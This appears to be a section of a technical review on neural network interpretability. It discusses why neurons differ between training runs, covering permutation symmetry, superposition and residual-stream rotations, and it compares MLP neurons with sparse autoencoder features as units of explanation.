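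The usefulness of the effect depends on how it is distributed across coordinates. An average gap of 0.02 could mean that every coordinate matches slightly better than a random direction, in which case there would be little point in studying single coordinates. It could also mean that about 3% of the coordinates have native partners with a correlation of 0.9, while the rest do no better than chance. Those few would be well worth studying, like the small minority of universal neurons in GPT-2. Reporting the gap for each coordinate would show which is closer to the truth.

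## Why neurons differ between runs

Networks trained from different seeds may have neurons with the same tuning in a different order, or the tuning itself may differ. Matching scores such as the permutation-correlation don't depend on neuron order, so reordering can't explain why trained networks score so far below 1. Researchers have proposed several causes for both kinds of difference, and have tested most of them by altering the suspected cause and checking whether the networks then agree more.

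### Interchangeable neurons

Every neuron in a layer starts with weights drawn from the same random distribution, and the training algorithm updates them all by the same rule. If we swap the initial weights of two neurons and change nothing else, training produces the same network with those two neurons swapped. So if exactly one of a layer's 512 neurons ends up responding to waterfalls in each of two independently initialized runs, the chance that it has the same position in both is 1 in 512.

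This fully explains why labels change. If it were the only difference between runs, one could reorder the neurons of one network and get the other. A popular way to test how close real networks come to this is to average their weights. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* if every network on the straight line between them in weight space performs about as well as they do. Researchers often check only the midpoint. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two networks and $L$ is the loss, the *barrier* is

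$$L\big(\tfrac12\theta_1+\tfrac12\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_1)+L(\theta_2)\big).$$

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can destroy that function if their hidden units are in different orders. Suppose network A's first hidden unit computes ReLU$(x_1)$, its second computes ReLU$(x_2)$, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, so its outgoing weights are −1 and 1. In the averaged network, both hidden units have incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5) and outgoing weights of zero, so the output is zero for every input. If we reorder B's units to match A's before averaging, the result is A.

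In 2022, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that independently trained networks are generally linearly mode connected once their neurons are reordered to match, meaning that no barrier of higher loss lies on the straight line between their weights. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) found some support for this in *Git Re-Basin*. They trained pairs of VGG-16 and ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at different widths, reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, and averaged the weights. A barrier remained at the usual width, but it fell to zero in much wider networks.

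The barrier could shrink with width because wide networks learn the same neurons in a different order, but Brown and colleagues argue that it could also shrink because wide networks are easier to average, however different their neurons are. In their ResNet20 experiment, described earlier, the barrier fell with width while the permutation-correlation hardly changed. They ran two more tests to find out why.

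In one experiment, they averaged the networks without reordering any neurons, and the barrier still fell considerably with width. They recalculated the statistics that batch normalisation uses to rescale each neuron, since those of the original networks don't suit the averaged network. An earlier study had skipped this step and missed the effect. In the other experiment, they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The random network had no learned neurons to share with the trained one, but the loss in accuracy from averaging again shrank as the networks got wider.

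Brown and colleagues conclude that wide networks tolerate noise better, and that when two networks are averaged, the second acts largely as noise. One possible reason is geometric. A neuron responds most strongly to a pattern when its $d$ incoming weights point exactly along it. Random weights of the same overall size are nearly perpendicular to the pattern, so they respond only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as strongly, or 10% for 100 inputs and 2.5% for 1,600. Real neurons' weights don't align this exactly with the patterns they detect, but the noise should still get weaker as layers get wider.

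*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada et al., 2025) reports results that fit this explanation. Reordering neurons tended to lower the barrier at every width, but in sufficiently wide networks the barrier was almost zero with or without reordering. A low barrier between wide networks is therefore weak evidence that they have the same neurons. Reordering helps narrower networks, so neuron order accounts for part of the difference between runs, but a barrier often remains.

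### Fixing each neuron's role

Another way to study labels is to build networks whose neurons aren't interchangeable. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this by fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values that training couldn't change. The layer's weight matrix becomes

$$W' = M\odot W + (1-M)\odot F,$$

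where $W$ contains the trainable weights, $F$ the fixed ones, and $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that selects between them. The symbol $\odot$ means that one multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Each neuron has a different pattern of fixed weights, and $F$ and $M$ are the same in every run.

They also tried a nonlinearity that isn't elementwise. It multiplies each neuron's sum by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a fixed random mixture of all the sums, so swapping two neurons changes the result. The table shows the barriers between independently trained networks.

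| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, neurons reordered | Mixing nonlinearity | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| The same, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph neural network | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Even without reordering, networks with fixed weights were easier to average than ordinary networks whose neurons had been reordered. Lim and colleagues suggest that the reordering algorithm may have missed the best permutation, or that other symmetries may matter too. A less interesting explanation may be that two networks with the same fixed weights share a large random component before training begins, and averaging leaves it intact. For the method to work well, the fixed weights had to be much larger than the trained ones, with a typical size of 1 compared with about 0.03 in one example.

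Bürgin and colleagues explain why the fixed weights have to be so large. They call neurons *identifiable* if different training runs consistently assign the same features to the same neurons. A network can have no exact permutation symmetry and still lack identifiable neurons, because identifiability depends on how much larger the trainable weights must be when two neurons trade roles. To measure this, they find the smallest trainable weights with which a given neuron can compute a given feature. Weight decay penalises large weights, and gradient-based training tends to find small ones even without it.

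Here is a version of one of their examples. A layer receives four inputs that carry two signals:

$$(s_1,\; 0.1\,s_1,\; s_2,\; 0.1\,s_2).$$

Neuron 1 receives only the first and last inputs, and neuron 2 receives only the middle two. To respond to $s_1$ with strength 1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1, while neuron 2 needs a weight of 10. For $s_2$, the weights are reversed. If each neuron responds to the signal for which it needs the smaller weight, the squared weights add up to 2. If the neurons swap signals, the total is 200, so training will almost certainly produce the same assignment every time.

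If we replace both 0.1s with 1, either neuron can respond to either signal with a weight of 1. The architecture still isn't symmetric, because each neuron still reads different inputs, but neither assignment is better, so the initial weights decide which neuron responds to which signal.

Real data are usually closer to the second case. A neuron with no connection to one pixel can get much the same information from correlated pixels. When Bürgin and colleagues fixed some weights at zero in networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, averaging the networks worked poorly unless they reordered the neurons, as with ordinary networks. They then made an artificial dataset from two random numbers, each copied to between one and ten of 20 inputs. Fixing some weights at zero was enough for the networks to average well when each number had one copy, but not when it had ten.

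Large fixed weights avoid this problem because they give each neuron a different starting point. Let $v_i$ be the part of neuron $i$'s fixed weights that acts on directions in which the inputs actually vary, and let $r_i$ be the corresponding part of its trained weights. If training can adjust every weight around its fixed value, the cost of swapping the roles of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

$$2\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2 + 2\,(v_j-v_i)\cdot(r_j-r_i).$$

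The first term dominates if the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones and the inputs vary in enough directions. If they vary in only two, a layer of 64 neurons will contain many pairs with nearly equal $v_i$, and these can swap roles easily. In an experiment with 64 neurons and large fixed weights, averaging two networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when the data had two dimensions, 15.7 points with eight and 6.1 points with 32. This probably also explains why Lim and colleagues had little success when they fixed only each neuron's bias, since a bias is a single number and many neurons in a wide layer will have similar ones.

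The neurons' activity is better evidence than averaging, which can be misleading. Bürgin and colleagues correlated the activity of neurons in the same position in two networks. As they made the fixed weights larger, this correlation approached the one for the best possible reordering, while the correlations for random orderings stayed well below it. So the intervention fixes the labels, but the neurons' tuning may not agree completely, because even the best reordering may leave many neurons without a close match.

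Fixing the labels this way also limits what the network can learn. If training can only make small changes to large random weights, the neurons stay close to random features. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in this situation can't approximate some functions well.

### Shared early layers

Neurons in later layers build on the features that earlier layers compute. Two networks with different early layers may therefore end up with different neurons in later layers, even if training would have produced the same ones from the same early features.

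To test this, Brown and colleagues trained a network A, copied its first few blocks into a new network B and froze them. They then trained the rest of B from new random weights. They did this with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and with a vision transformer on ImageNet. Sharing just two blocks clearly raised the permutation-correlation.

They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other, a technique known as *stitching*. Stitching usually uses a small trained layer to translate between the two networks. Here they used none, so each neuron's output went to the position with the same number, and the combined network could work only if the neuron numbering also matched. For the ConvNeXt models, the combined network's error also fell when the two networks shared two blocks.

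The shared blocks therefore seem to affect both tuning and labels. Starting from the same early features would make the two networks' tuning agree more, but it doesn't explain why neurons in B's new layers had the same labels, since those layers started with fresh random weights. Brown and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was responsible. It carries channel 12 of the frozen blocks straight into channel 12 of the blocks after them, which would make later layers more likely to keep using that channel for related information.

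One version of this idea was tested by removing the nonlinearity that acts on the residual stream in a ResNet-20. The results were largely the same, so the effect doesn't depend on whether the stream is fully linear. However, both versions of the network kept the connections that carry each channel forward, and these could still make the labels agree. A comparison with a network that lacks these connections would be more informative.

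Brown and colleagues measure agreement by averaging the permutation-correlation over all layers, but the frozen blocks are identical in both networks. If the average includes them, it will rise even if the later layers match no better than before. Scores for the newly trained layers alone would make the case more convincing.

These results fit rather well with the rotation experiment on the Myrtle-CNN, where the early layers tolerated random rotation better than the later ones. Several sets of early features may work about equally well, but once a network has learned one set, its later layers adapt to it.

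### Different ways to pack the same features

Superposition can cause neurons to be tuned differently in two networks that represent exactly the same features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, four sparse features fit into two dimensions as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If the features are equally important, all three possible pairings work equally well.

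Suppose that two runs choose different pairs and that each pair lies along one neuron's axis:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_3 - x_4$ |
| Run B | $x_1 - x_3$ | $x_2 - x_4$ |

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best one-to-one matching of neurons between the two runs has an average correlation of only 0.5. Both runs represent all four features, but reordering the neurons in one run can't make them match those in the other.

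In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) work out more generally how this lowers matching scores. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, even the best pairs of neurons correlate at only $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.58 for three features per neuron.

Longon and colleagues then tested whether different seeds lead to different packings. They trained pairs of small ReLU networks, identical except for their initial weights, to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and recover them. They picked out the features that both networks in a pair represented and compared how the neurons combined them. Almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

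Next, they trained a *sparse autoencoder* on each network's activations. This is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a larger learned set. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature. For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, the learned directions matched across seeds much better than the neurons did. With 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features, the score approached 1. They used an autoencoder with random weights as a control, to check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more directions and sparser activity.

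With only eight neurons, separating the features lowered the score. Longon and colleagues think this happened because the two networks represented rather different features. So when capacity is limited, tuning can differ because the networks pack the same features differently or because they keep different ones. The capacity model that Dravid and colleagues use to explain why only some neurons recur involves the first cause, since it assumes all models rank features in the same order.

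Real networks show a similar pattern, but we don't know which features they should contain. Longon and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds, and found that separating the features improved the matches between networks in deep layers.

#### Superposition and measures that ignore rotation

A similarity measure that ignores rotation might avoid this problem. If two networks scored high on such a measure but low on neuron matching, they would seem to represent the same information along different axes. Low scores on both would suggest that they represent different things.

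Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that the second conclusion can be wrong. Let $z$ be the list of feature strengths for an input and let the columns of $A$ be the directions of the features, so that the activation vector is $y = Az$. Common rotation-independent measures compare how similar two inputs $i$ and $j$ are within each network, and this similarity is

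$$y_i \cdot y_j = z_i^\top A^\top A\, z_j.$$

The matrix $A^\top A$ records how much the feature directions overlap, which changes when the features are packed differently but not when they are rotated together. If two networks pack the same $n$ features into $m$ neurons in independent random ways, their expected similarity score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, this is about 0.09, even though the networks represent the same features. In simulations, networks sharing only some features could score higher than networks sharing all of them, if the networks sharing all of them packed their features more tightly.

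Trained networks don't pack features at random, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that random packing is a worst case. So they also trained pairs of networks to compress sparse features so that a decoder could recover them. As the compression increased, the raw activations still became less similar, but the recovered features matched closely until the compression was too strong for accurate recovery. In pretrained image and language models, the features from sparse autoencoders also matched more closely than the raw activations did.

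#### Features that share a neuron by accident

A neuron can represent several features even when its layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) call this *incidental polysemanticity*. Random initial weights may link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

If each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features should share a neuron, because there are 4,950 pairs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same one. A different seed will produce different pairs, so some neurons in each run will have tuning that doesn't recur in the other run.

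With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs falls to 0.5. If accidental sharing were the main reason neurons differ between runs, wider networks should match much better. But the permutation-correlation in the ResNet20 experiment hardly changed with width. Accidental sharing could still matter if wider networks also learn more features.

### Rotations of the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what a transformer computes, so different runs could represent the same features in the stream along axes that differ by a rotation.

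McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that most of the difference between runs is a rotation. He compared small transformers with 104,000 parameters that he had trained on bracket sequences, and separately compared nine published versions of Pythia-70m with different seeds. When he trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one model and applied it to another, the reconstructions in most layers were worse than guessing the average activation every time.

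He then ran both models on the same inputs and calculated the rotation $R$ that best aligned their activations. After this rotation, the same autoencoder captured 97% to 99% of the variance in the small transformers and 85% to 99% in Pythia.

The rotations also looked random. If $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and $d$ is the number of coordinates, then

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

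where $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation, this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. Pythia-70m has 512 residual coordinates, which gives 32.00, and the average measured distance was 31.99.

However, a random permutation of 512 coordinates would be almost exactly as far from $I$, so this figure doesn't show whether the models differ in tuning or only in labels. A more useful figure is the distance from $R$ to the nearest permutation, which would be zero if only the labels had changed. McCann measured 29.6, about the distance expected for a random rotation.

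The improved reconstructions are weaker evidence than they appear. In the small transformers, the autoencoder also captured 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. So a good reconstruction may show only that the rotation has aligned the directions in which activations vary most. The fitted rotation may also look random partly because the data hardly constrain it in directions where activations vary little.

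Checking whether individual features are active on the same inputs is more informative. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two models was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. If the models differed only by a rotation, the correlation after it would be 1. McCann accepts that a smaller difference of another kind remains, and he hasn't tested any model larger than Pythia-70m.

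De Varda and colleagues found that native residual coordinates are slightly easier to match between runs than rotated ones, in Pythia models among others. If the rotation between runs were completely random, the native coordinates would be no easier to match. The two findings needn't conflict if the rotation is nearly random and training slightly favors some axes, perhaps through Adam.

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the activity of MLP neurons, so rotation can't explain why they differ between runs. McCann tried to align the weights of his small transformers by rotating the stream, reordering and rescaling the MLP neurons, and adjusting the attention heads. The weights still didn't match, and the largest remaining differences were in the second MLP.

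## Explaining a model with neurons or with learned features

The neurons of a trained model can help explain that model even if other models don't have the same neurons. To find out why a model completed a sentence with "Austin", a researcher needs units that are few enough to examine, have roles a person can describe, and produce the answer. Many interpretability researchers concluded that MLP neurons don't meet these conditions, so they turned to directions that sparse autoencoders learn from the activations. Several studies in 2026 challenge that conclusion.

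### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations behind the move away from neurons: single neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to describe. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to legal citations and less strongly to recipes. Someone who reads the twenty passages that activate it most may see only citations, and would then wrongly predict that it doesn't respond to recipes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that methods which explain a neuron in a single pass often miss such additional meanings.

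Automatic explanations put a number on the problem. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. They showed GPT-4 some passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. They gave GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict the neuron's activations on other passages.
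3. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

Only about 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which a description accounts for roughly half of a neuron's variance. But a low score doesn't prove that a neuron has no simple meaning. GPT-4 may have missed the pattern in step 1 or misapplied a correct description in step 2.

A sparse autoencoder looks for better units in the same activations. It computes

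$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where $x$ is the model's activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $f$ is a much longer list of feature strengths. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. For the pentagon from *Toy Models*, an autoencoder with five entries could give each of the five features its own entry. In early tests on a one-layer transformer, a human rater who didn't know which were which found learned features much easier to interpret than neurons.

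An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly. If it captures 90% of the variance, the other 10% still affects the model's output, and an explanation in terms of features has to include it as an unexplained remainder. An explanation in terms of neurons has no such remainder because neurons are the model's own activations.

### Circuits built from MLP neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two kinds of unit by building circuits from them. A circuit is a small part of the network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, using four kinds of sentence:

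| Start of the sentence | Correct verb |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and another 40 to test them. One sentence in each pair has a singular subject and the other has a plural subject. The measure $m$ is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

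To test a circuit $C$, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation. If $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

*Completeness* uses the same formula, but fixes the units in the circuit and leaves all the others free. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the intact model scores "are" 6 points higher than "is", and the fully fixed model scores them equally. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 5.4, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the other units still give a difference of 3 when the circuit is fixed, completeness is 0.5, because they can produce half the original difference without it.

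#### Where to measure an MLP

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because of where researchers measured them. In Llama, an MLP block computes

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h,$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of $h$ are the MLP neurons. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, the "down-projection", turns them into the output $y$, which the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier work on circuits had used the entries of $y$ as its "neurons".

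But the entries of $y$ are residual coordinates, so the architecture doesn't privilege their axes as it does those of $h$.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 and an outgoing weight vector of length 1, spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of $y$. The neuron adds about 0.08 to each coordinate. A circuit built from $h$ needs one unit to include this neuron, while a circuit built from $y$ needs thousands, each of which also carries contributions from other neurons.

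In the experiment, circuits built from the neuron activations $h$ were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the MLP outputs $y$. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis of the MLP activations. The privileged basis probably explains a large part of the difference, but $h$ also has more units to choose from, since each layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Building circuits from a rotated $h$ would isolate the effect of the axes, because the number of units would stay the same.

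#### A better way to choose units

Even with the right measuring point, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits when Arora and colleagues ranked units by *integrated gradients*. This method moves a unit's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the effects of these steps on $m$. It is noisy in deep models, and each step requires another pass through the network.

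They replaced it with *RelP*, which needs only one pass. RelP temporarily treats each nonlinear operation as a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. SiLU, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, this number is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed, which preserves this output. Multiplying the input by SiLU's slope at that point, 1.09, would instead give 2.18. RelP treats normalisation and attention similarly. It uses these linear versions only to rank the units, and the final tests use the unaltered model.

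With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which matched the circuits built from autoencoder features. This count treats one neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Neurons also worked well when the researchers chose units without paired sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusions.

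This shows that neurons can do as well as one published set of autoencoders on a simple grammatical task. Other autoencoders might still do better, and people may not be able to understand even a small circuit. Arora and colleagues also traced the connections between neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

#### From Dallas to Austin

To study a behaviour with recognisable steps, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used learned features to find separate steps for Dallas, Texas and Austin in another model. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

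Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's answer, usually in the expected way. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

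One neuron had a surprisingly large effect. According to its automatically generated description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Varying its activation on 50 questions about state capitals could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

The interventions are good evidence that these neurons matter. The diagram of six groups is weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons for having meaningful descriptions, and the other 234 also contribute to the answer.

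### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

If learned features were the model's true units, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same language model, with the same text in the same order, and changing only the autoencoders' random initial weights.

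Each autoencoder entry has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose found the best one-to-one matching for the encoder directions and, separately, for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold isn't very strict, since directions up to about 45 degrees apart can meet it.

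Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on an MLP of the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 at identifying the right passages, where 0.5 is chance. The other autoencoder had no similar feature, so a single autoencoder can miss features that a person would find meaningful.

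Agreement was higher for older autoencoders, which use ReLU and a penalty on total activity, than for the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 using ReLU autoencoders with fewer features. Agreement increased with longer training and decreased with larger autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

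This 30% is not comparable to the 1 to 5% of neurons that are universal in GPT-2 and Pythia. The neuron figure comes from training the model again, whereas the feature figure comes from training only the autoencoder again, which leaves every neuron in the model unchanged.

Autoencoders trained on two models can learn different features because the models differ or because of randomness in training the autoencoders. If two autoencoders on one model share 30% of their features, and two autoencoders on different models also share 30%, the models may not differ at all in the features they represent. Researchers can separate the two effects by training several autoencoders on each model and comparing the agreement within models with the agreement between them.

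Learned features matched better than neurons between separately trained networks in experiments by Longon and colleagues, at least when the networks represented most of the same features. Learned features may therefore be better for describing what several models have in common, although neurons are more reproducible units for describing a single model.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata published the broadest defence of neurons, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked on the OpenAI study that could explain so few neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and argues in it that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence that had convinced them that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

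The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that both contain a V shape. The same neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He calls it *recursive generalisation* when a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. For example, one language neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

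Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed to be arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this to problems in the architecture and weak tools. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

For language models, he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a *pole*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Counting poles makes some difference to the result, because a neuron that responds positively to French and negatively to football has two poles, each with one main job, but most earlier work would have called the neuron polysemantic.

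The contrast with the 1.7% from 2023 made the essay famous. But the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, so they aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL both times. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model. The criteria still differ, because in 2023 a description had to predict the neuron's activations, and a neuron can have one main meaning even if its description predicts them poorly.

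Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Loose definitions are a serious problem for any description found after the fact, because with enough effort a person can find something in common between many pairs of things. But the V-shape description makes predictions that researchers can test on images that nobody used to come up with it. Nanda also told the Hindustan Times that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

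#### How many neurons a model uses at once

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They conclude that MLP neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. In a Qwen model that activates only some of its parts, called "experts", for each token, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

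These sparsity figures come from a single model. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold because larger models have many more neurons.

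As models grow, a typical neuron should therefore become easier to describe, because a smaller share of neurons is active on each token and so each neuron is irrelevant to more tokens. But the number of active neurons rises, so a full account of any one prediction involves more of them. Neither figure shows that the active neurons have recognisable meanings.

#### What a neuron adds to the output

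Shone and Dunlap suggest looking at what a neuron contributes to the output, as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", so its effect has a single description, even though its inputs make it seem polysemantic. The automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't include "John".

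In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have different roles on different occasions, so this doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

Neurons also did fairly well in practical tests in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). When used to detect harmful text without any extra training, neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

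#### Functions that don't line up with neurons

Other work suggests that neurons are often too small or too mixed to be the right units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ask whether a network keeps two functions in separate parts. They test for a *double dissociation*, in which removing one part harms only the first function and removing the other harms only the second.

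Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one task, the network has to respond in the opposite direction from a stimulus. In another, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They tried to separate these two tasks by assigning whole neurons to each, by rotating the axes before assigning them, and by using a more general linear map. The table gives their dissociation score, which is 0 if the tasks can't be separated.

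| Nonlinearity | Whole neurons | After rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Softplus activations are never negative, but tanh activations range from −1 to 1. The efficient-coding theorems also favoured the neuron axes only when activity was non-negative, so the difference is in the direction we would expect from them. Since both nonlinearities are elementwise, the difference is also further evidence that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee specialised neurons.

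The tanh network clearly shows that a network can have separate parts without having specialised neurons. It is weaker evidence against Cammarata's claims about language models. For language models, Saha and colleagues used the average activations of a late layer, which in a transformer would normally be coordinates of the residual stream. They found directions that separate grammar from meaning, but this is little evidence about whether individual MLP neurons have one main job.

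In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) look for separate meanings within single MLP neurons. For each neuron, they search for a direction that lies close to its weight vector and strongly affects only a few tokens, which gives high kurtosis across the vocabulary. They then hide the tokens that direction affects most and search again. They call the resulting directions *vocabulary channels*, and each is meant to capture one of the neuron's meanings.

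To check each channel, a language model wrote texts that match the channel's description and neutral texts for comparison. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones for 71% of channels. The best alternative based on autoencoder features reached 49%, and chance was 25%. Removing a channel from the weights selectively disabled the corresponding part of the neuron's behaviour.

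This is evidence for starting with neurons and against stopping there. A description that gives a neuron one main meaning may be correct for its strongest activations but omit several weaker ones. However, the method searches each weight vector 50 times, so the number of channels it returns doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

### Training models to have cleaner units

Researchers can also change the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues replaced the usual nonlinearity in transformer MLPs with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU:

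$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The fraction is large only if neuron $i$ is much more active than the others in its layer. Pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature represented by a dedicated neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of its strength.

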